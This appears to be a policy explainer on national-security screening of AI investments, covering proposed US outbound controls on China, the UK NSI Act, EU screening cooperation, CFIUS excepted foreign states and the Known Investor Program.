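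Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to identify the advanced models with any single benchmark. The DeepSeek calculation supports that view. But a flat ban also covers a Chinese company that makes software for sorting parcels, and the Treasury would lose the reports it defended in 2024 as a source of information.

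The proposal would also make it harder to escape the rule by moving abroad. Rhodium Group connects this to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. The Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment in Manus by Benchmark, an American venture fund. Under the proposal, a company could count as Chinese if its main business activities are in China or a Chinese person can direct its management. Americans who run foreign companies would have to report notifiable deals they knowingly direct.

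The new rule would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026) in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. The final version may differ, and until it takes effect, investors still have to calculate compute under the current rule.

### The UK and the EU

The UK appears to have no dedicated programme for outbound investment. But the NSI Act can apply to foreign companies that operate in the UK or supply customers there, and to assets used in connection with activities in the UK. If a British AI company transfers its source code to a joint venture it has set up in China, the government can call in the transfer for review. The government used its power over assets to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision technology to a Chinese company.

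The British government would find it much harder to stop an investment that sends only money abroad. A British fund can usually buy 10% of a Chinese AI laboratory without review if the laboratory has no business in the UK and the fund gains no material influence over it. The British system therefore protects technology that is already in the country, but mostly does not restrict the contacts and advice that worried American officials.

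The European Commission is still collecting evidence. In January 2025 it recommended that member states review their investors' deals outside the EU in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, including deals dating back to the start of 2021. The review covers all non-EU countries, although the Commission asked governments to pay particular attention to risk. It asked for final reports by 30 June 2026.

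The EU's recommendation on outbound investment is not binding, and EU investors still have no general duty to report outbound investments. The EU's new screening regulation covers inbound investment, so a binding outbound system would need separate legislation. For some years yet, a French fund will probably be able to make investments that are closed to an American one.

### Can other investors replace American money?

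Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". If he is right, it makes little sense for the US to deny a Chinese laboratory chips while US citizens fund it. The investment controls also mean that the government doesn't have to judge each company's promises about how it will use a model.

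The usual objection is that China has plenty of money, and that European, Gulf and Asian investors can supply more. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and did not need American venture capital. If another investor takes an American's place, the laboratory is no worse off, but the American loses the profit and a view of what the laboratory is doing. Some commenters in 2024 also feared damage to American competitiveness. The problem is worse in biotechnology, which the proposal would add to the rule, because European drug companies could keep buying into Chinese research when their American rivals no longer could.

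Defenders of the controls reply that other investors can replace the money more easily than the help that comes with it. A Chinese state fund can invest as much as an American fund, but it may not be able to offer the same introductions in California or credibility with foreign customers. This is a decent argument for restricting venture capital in young companies, but it is weaker for a large laboratory that already has money and famous researchers, and weaker still when the American investor is passive.

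Neither side has much direct evidence. To test the reply, researchers would have to compare similar Chinese start-ups with and without American backers, but the better start-ups probably attract the better-known investors, which would bias the comparison. The 2024 rule allowed for some of this doubt by banning only the deals that looked most dangerous and collecting information on others. The proposed ban would cover developers for whom an American investor makes little difference, so the case for it depends more on other countries adopting similar controls. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to do so.

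## How far do allies coordinate, and do they trust each other's investors?

Allied governments coordinate investment screening by sharing information about deals, bringing their rules closer together and, in some cases, giving each other's investors easier treatment. EU law requires member states to share information. The UK and the US can share it with allies, but their screening laws don't require them to. Only the US system gives exemptions to investors from selected allied countries, and CFIUS can still review deals that give these investors control of a business.

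### How EU governments share cases

A French AI company may supply software to the German police or the Polish army, so selling the company can create risks outside France. The EU's cooperation mechanism, which has operated since October 2020, lets other governments raise such risks before France decides.

Under the 2019 regulation, when a member state formally screens a deal, other member states can comment if they think the deal threatens their own security or if they have useful information. The screening state must consider their comments and any opinion from the Commission before it decides.

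From January 2028, the European Union's new regulation will narrow a state's duty to notify the others and the Commission. If the target falls within the common minimum scope, which includes certain AI developers, the screening state must notify the deal within 15 calendar days of the filing in any of these cases:

- A non-EU government controls the investor.
- The investor or someone connected to it is under EU sanctions.
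- A member state has refused one of the investor's earlier deals, or the investor significantly or repeatedly broke the conditions attached to one.

Otherwise, the state must usually notify a deal only if it opens an in-depth investigation and the target either takes part in a listed EU programme or belongs to a group with a subsidiary in another member state. It then has 45 days from the filing to notify the deal. It must also notify any other screened deal that it thinks could harm another member state's security.

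Suppose the Singaporean fund buys 30% of a French developer covered by the EU's AI entry. If the government of Singapore controls the fund, France must notify the deal within 15 days. If the fund is private and the developer operates only in France, the other governments might never hear of the deal. The narrower duty to notify should save a lot of work, because the Commission closes most cases at the preliminary stage. But it relies on French officials to notice if a foreign state controls an apparently private fund.

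After a notification, the deadlines in calendar days are:

| Step | Other member states | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Announce an intention to respond | 15 days from notification | 20 days from notification |
| Respond without asking for more information | 20 days from notification | 30 days from notification |
| Respond after asking for more information | 15 days from receiving it | 25 days from receiving it |

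France must wait until the relevant deadline has passed before it decides, except in an emergency. Any state that commented can ask for a meeting, as can the Commission if it issued an opinion. Within seven days of its decision taking effect, France must tell them what it decided and explain any disagreement with them. The 2019 regulation requires such an explanation only when France departs from a Commission opinion on a deal that affects an EU project or programme.

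The Commission will also be able to issue an opinion on several deals together, which could help if one buyer were acquiring small AI companies across Europe. By July 2027 it must set up a secure database of notified deals and their outcomes, including those since October 2020. A French official screening an investor could then find out that Spain had blocked the same investor.

Companies that need approval in several states must try to file everywhere on the same day. Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* (2026) predicts that closer cooperation will make it harder for investors to stagger their filings.

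### What the UK and the US can share

Since Brexit, the UK has been outside this mechanism, so British officials don't receive its notifications and have no formal right to comment. The new regulation allows member states and the Commission to cooperate with non-EU governments, and its preamble encourages them to exchange information with "like-minded" ones, but it doesn't require them to. Governments may use information from the mechanism only for the purpose they received it for, unless whoever supplied it agrees to another use. France could therefore share its own concerns with the UK more easily than it could pass on Germany's.

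Section 54 of the NSI Act lets the British minister disclose information obtained under the Act to foreign public authorities, for purposes that include protecting national security. US law generally keeps CFIUS filings confidential, but FIRRMA allows the Treasury, as the committee's chair, to authorise disclosure to an ally or partner as far as national security requires. The parties to a deal can also consent to disclosure.

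These powers let officials in London and Washington share information about a fund that is buying AI companies in both countries. There appears to be no public count of how often they do so.

### What governments have promised each other

In trade terms announced in May 2025, the UK and the US promised to cooperate on investment security and export controls. The terms are not legally binding. The EU and the US made a similar political commitment in their joint trade statement that August, covering reviews of inbound and outbound investment. The statement mentions AI separately, saying that the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

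Other declarations deal more directly with AI but less with screening. The UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal, signed in September 2025, is a non-binding memorandum mostly about joint work on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI is mainly about helping businesses and public services adopt it. In 2023 the G7 recognised that controls on outbound investment could be important, and the COINS Act now directs US officials to encourage allies to adopt such controls.

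None of these declarations requires a government to screen an AI deal or follow an ally's decision. If the US blocked a fund from buying an American AI company, the UK could still let the same fund buy a British one.

### Excepted foreign states

Investors from an "excepted foreign state" can be exempt from some CFIUS rules. According to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Excepted Foreign States*, Australia, Canada and the UK have held this status since February 2020 and New Zealand since January 2022. Together with the United States, these countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Treasury explains in *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations* that it chose Australia, Canada and the UK because they share intelligence with the United States and their defence industries are integrated with America's.

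An investor must meet several conditions beyond being based in one of these countries. According to Mondaq's *The Excepted Foreign State Club Gets Bigger*, it must be organised under the law of the United States or an excepted state and have its principal place of business in one of them. At least 75% of its board members must be nationals of these countries, and any foreign shareholder with 10% or more must come from an excepted state.

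*31 C.F.R. § 800.233* also sets a minimum for total ownership. Qualifying owners must together hold a majority of the investor if its shares trade mainly on an exchange in the United States or an excepted state, and at least 80% if they don't. An investor can lose the exemption for a deal if it stops meeting these requirements within three years of completion.

If the Singaporean fund set up a London subsidiary to buy into an American AI company, the subsidiary would fail the ownership tests. A fund organised in Jersey or the Cayman Islands would also fail, even if all its managers worked in London, because the UK's status does not extend to the Crown Dependencies or the British Overseas Territories. Many investment funds are organised there, so the exemption helps fewer British managers than the list of countries suggests.

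According to O'Melveny's *CFIUS Determines that New Zealand and the United Kingdom Meet Requirements*, qualifying investors are exempt from CFIUS's mandatory filing requirement and from its powers over non-controlling investments and real estate. A qualifying British fund could buy 20% of an American developer of export-controlled AI software and take a board seat without a CFIUS review, if it did not gain control. The developer would still need any export licence required to send the software to Britain.

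If the fund bought the whole company, it would not have to file, but CFIUS could review the deal at any time. The exemption covers only the powers and duties that FIRRMA added. It does not limit CFIUS's older power to review any deal that gives a foreign buyer control. The definition of control in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* includes a "dominant minority" of the votes, so CFIUS could also review some minority stakes.

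Many investors from excepted states still file. British investors submitted 11 declarations in 2025, and Canadian investors submitted 15 notices and nine declarations, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). Many probably filed because they were buying control and wanted the safe harbor. Others may not have qualified for the exemption.

The status also encourages countries to adopt similar rules. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026) explains that to keep it, a country must have "a robust process to analyze foreign investments for national security risks" and to coordinate with the United States. CFIUS confirmed in January 2022 that Australia and Canada met this requirement. It waited to confirm the UK because the NSI Act had only just come into force, according to Akin's *CFIUS Formally Determines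 United Kingdom and New Zealand Will Remain Foreign Excepted*.

Japan may be the next candidate for excepted status. In May 2026 its parliament passed amendments that create a review body drawn from several ministries, and they must take effect by June 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New FDI Regulations in Japan and Interagency Oversight Akin to US CFIUS* (2026). The US Treasury had offered to share its expertise, Jiji Press reported in *U.S. to Support Introduction of Japan-Version CFIUS* (2026). Debevoise & Plimpton think the reforms may support Japan's case.

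### The Known Investor Program

The Known Investor Program would favour individual investors rather than whole countries. In his America First Investment Policy of 21 February 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a "fast-track" process for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury announced the programme in May and tested it on a group of frequent filers in the second half of the year. On 6 February 2026 it published proposed eligibility criteria and asked for comments by 18 March.

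The Treasury does not appear to have issued any rules for the programme since then. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, said in September that the programme was still in its pilot phase, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026).

Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) points out that the proposed tests do not formally limit the programme to particular countries. A Singaporean fund could qualify even though Singapore is not an excepted state. It would need to have filed at least three separate deals with CFIUS in the past three years and expect to file another within 12 months. CFIUS would also need to have cleared at least one of those deals, or have been unable to reach a conclusion on a declaration.

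An analysis on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) sets out the other tests, which concern "adversary countries", including China and Russia. The government of such a country may not hold 10% or more of the investor or have the right to appoint a director. No company based in an adversary country, and no national of one, may hold more than 25%. None of the investor's directors or officers may be a national of an adversary country or mainly located in one. The investor must also not be on any of several US blacklists, and may not knowingly use components from certain blacklisted suppliers.

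Some of these tests are much stricter than others. A fund with 40% of its employees in Shanghai could pass the staffing test, which allows up to half, but a single Chinese director would disqualify it.

Investors who pass would answer a long questionnaire about their owners, partners and investment plans, so CFIUS would already know much of what it needs about them before their next deal. They would still have to make any compulsory filing, and CFIUS has said that the programme will not change its jurisdiction or the legal process for reviews.

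The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that members would save much time. CFIUS already clears many frequent filers in the first stage of review, and it would still have to examine the American company and any co-investors outside the programme. An investor who makes one large AI deal every few years could not join.

### Should allied investors get easier treatment?

The main argument for such schemes is that officials have limited time. If CFIUS doesn't have to investigate the same Canadian pension fund repeatedly, it can look harder at buyers it knows nothing about. Even critics of the American plan accept this. *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026), by two researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supports faster reviews for low-risk allied investors. But it says the greater problem is hidden ownership,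 which a voluntary programme does little to expose.

In 2016, Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm based in California and funded by the Chinese state, offered $1.3 billion for the chipmaker Lattice. President Trump blocked the deal the following year. In another case, the Chinese group Fosun bought an insurer of American intelligence officials in 2015, and CFIUS examined the deal only afterwards.

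In the Lattice case the buyer posed as an American company, and in the Fosun case nobody filed before the deal closed. Neither case involved a trusted allied investor, so they are better evidence for finding unfiled deals and requiring companies to disclose their owners than for abandoning the programme. Swift and Soh recommend such disclosure, and they also want CFIUS to disqualify investors from some countries whose companies help adversaries evade sanctions. They mention intermediaries in Turkey and Singapore, but this rule could exclude an honest Singaporean fund because some oil traders helped evade sanctions.

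The ownership tests deal with the risk more directly, but the 25% limits appear to apply to each shareholder separately, so several Chinese companies could together own much more of a fund. A fund's investors can also change after it joins, so the programme's safety depends a good deal on how often members have to update their information. The Treasury has asked for views on how often that should be.

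The UK offers no equivalent exemption from its duty to notify. Dan Spacie's commentary for RUSI describes the British system as a "cases, not countries" regime. According to the commentary, buyers with US links were involved in 23% of the deals the government called in during 2025-26, buyers with Chinese links in 30% and buyers with British links in 52%. Some deals count under more than one country.

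EU law also leaves little room for an American-style list of favoured countries, because national screening rules may not discriminate between non-EU countries. Officials can still consider an investor's own circumstances, including whether its home country's law could force it to share information with intelligence services.

The British approach takes account of the risk that an American buyer, even one with no Chinese money, could close a British supplier or move its work to California. Checks on the buyer's owners can't remove that risk. Spacie reports that political concern in Britain about dependence on American technology has grown since Trump's re-election. The usual reply is that British companies need foreign capital, and that blocking American buyers wouldn't replace the American chips and cloud services Britain already uses.

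Governments can sometimes resolve their concerns about an allied investor by attaching conditions to the deal. In 2025 the British government let a subsidiary of the American company Quantum Design buy Oxford NanoScience, which makes equipment for quantum research, but required it to keep manufacturing in the UK and supplying from there. In the US, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025, but CFIUS later agreed conditions for the deal under President Trump.

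A supply condition would probably protect Britain less well if the company developed AI models. The new owner could keep supplying the existing model while moving the researchers to another country, and within a year or two British customers would have an obsolete product.
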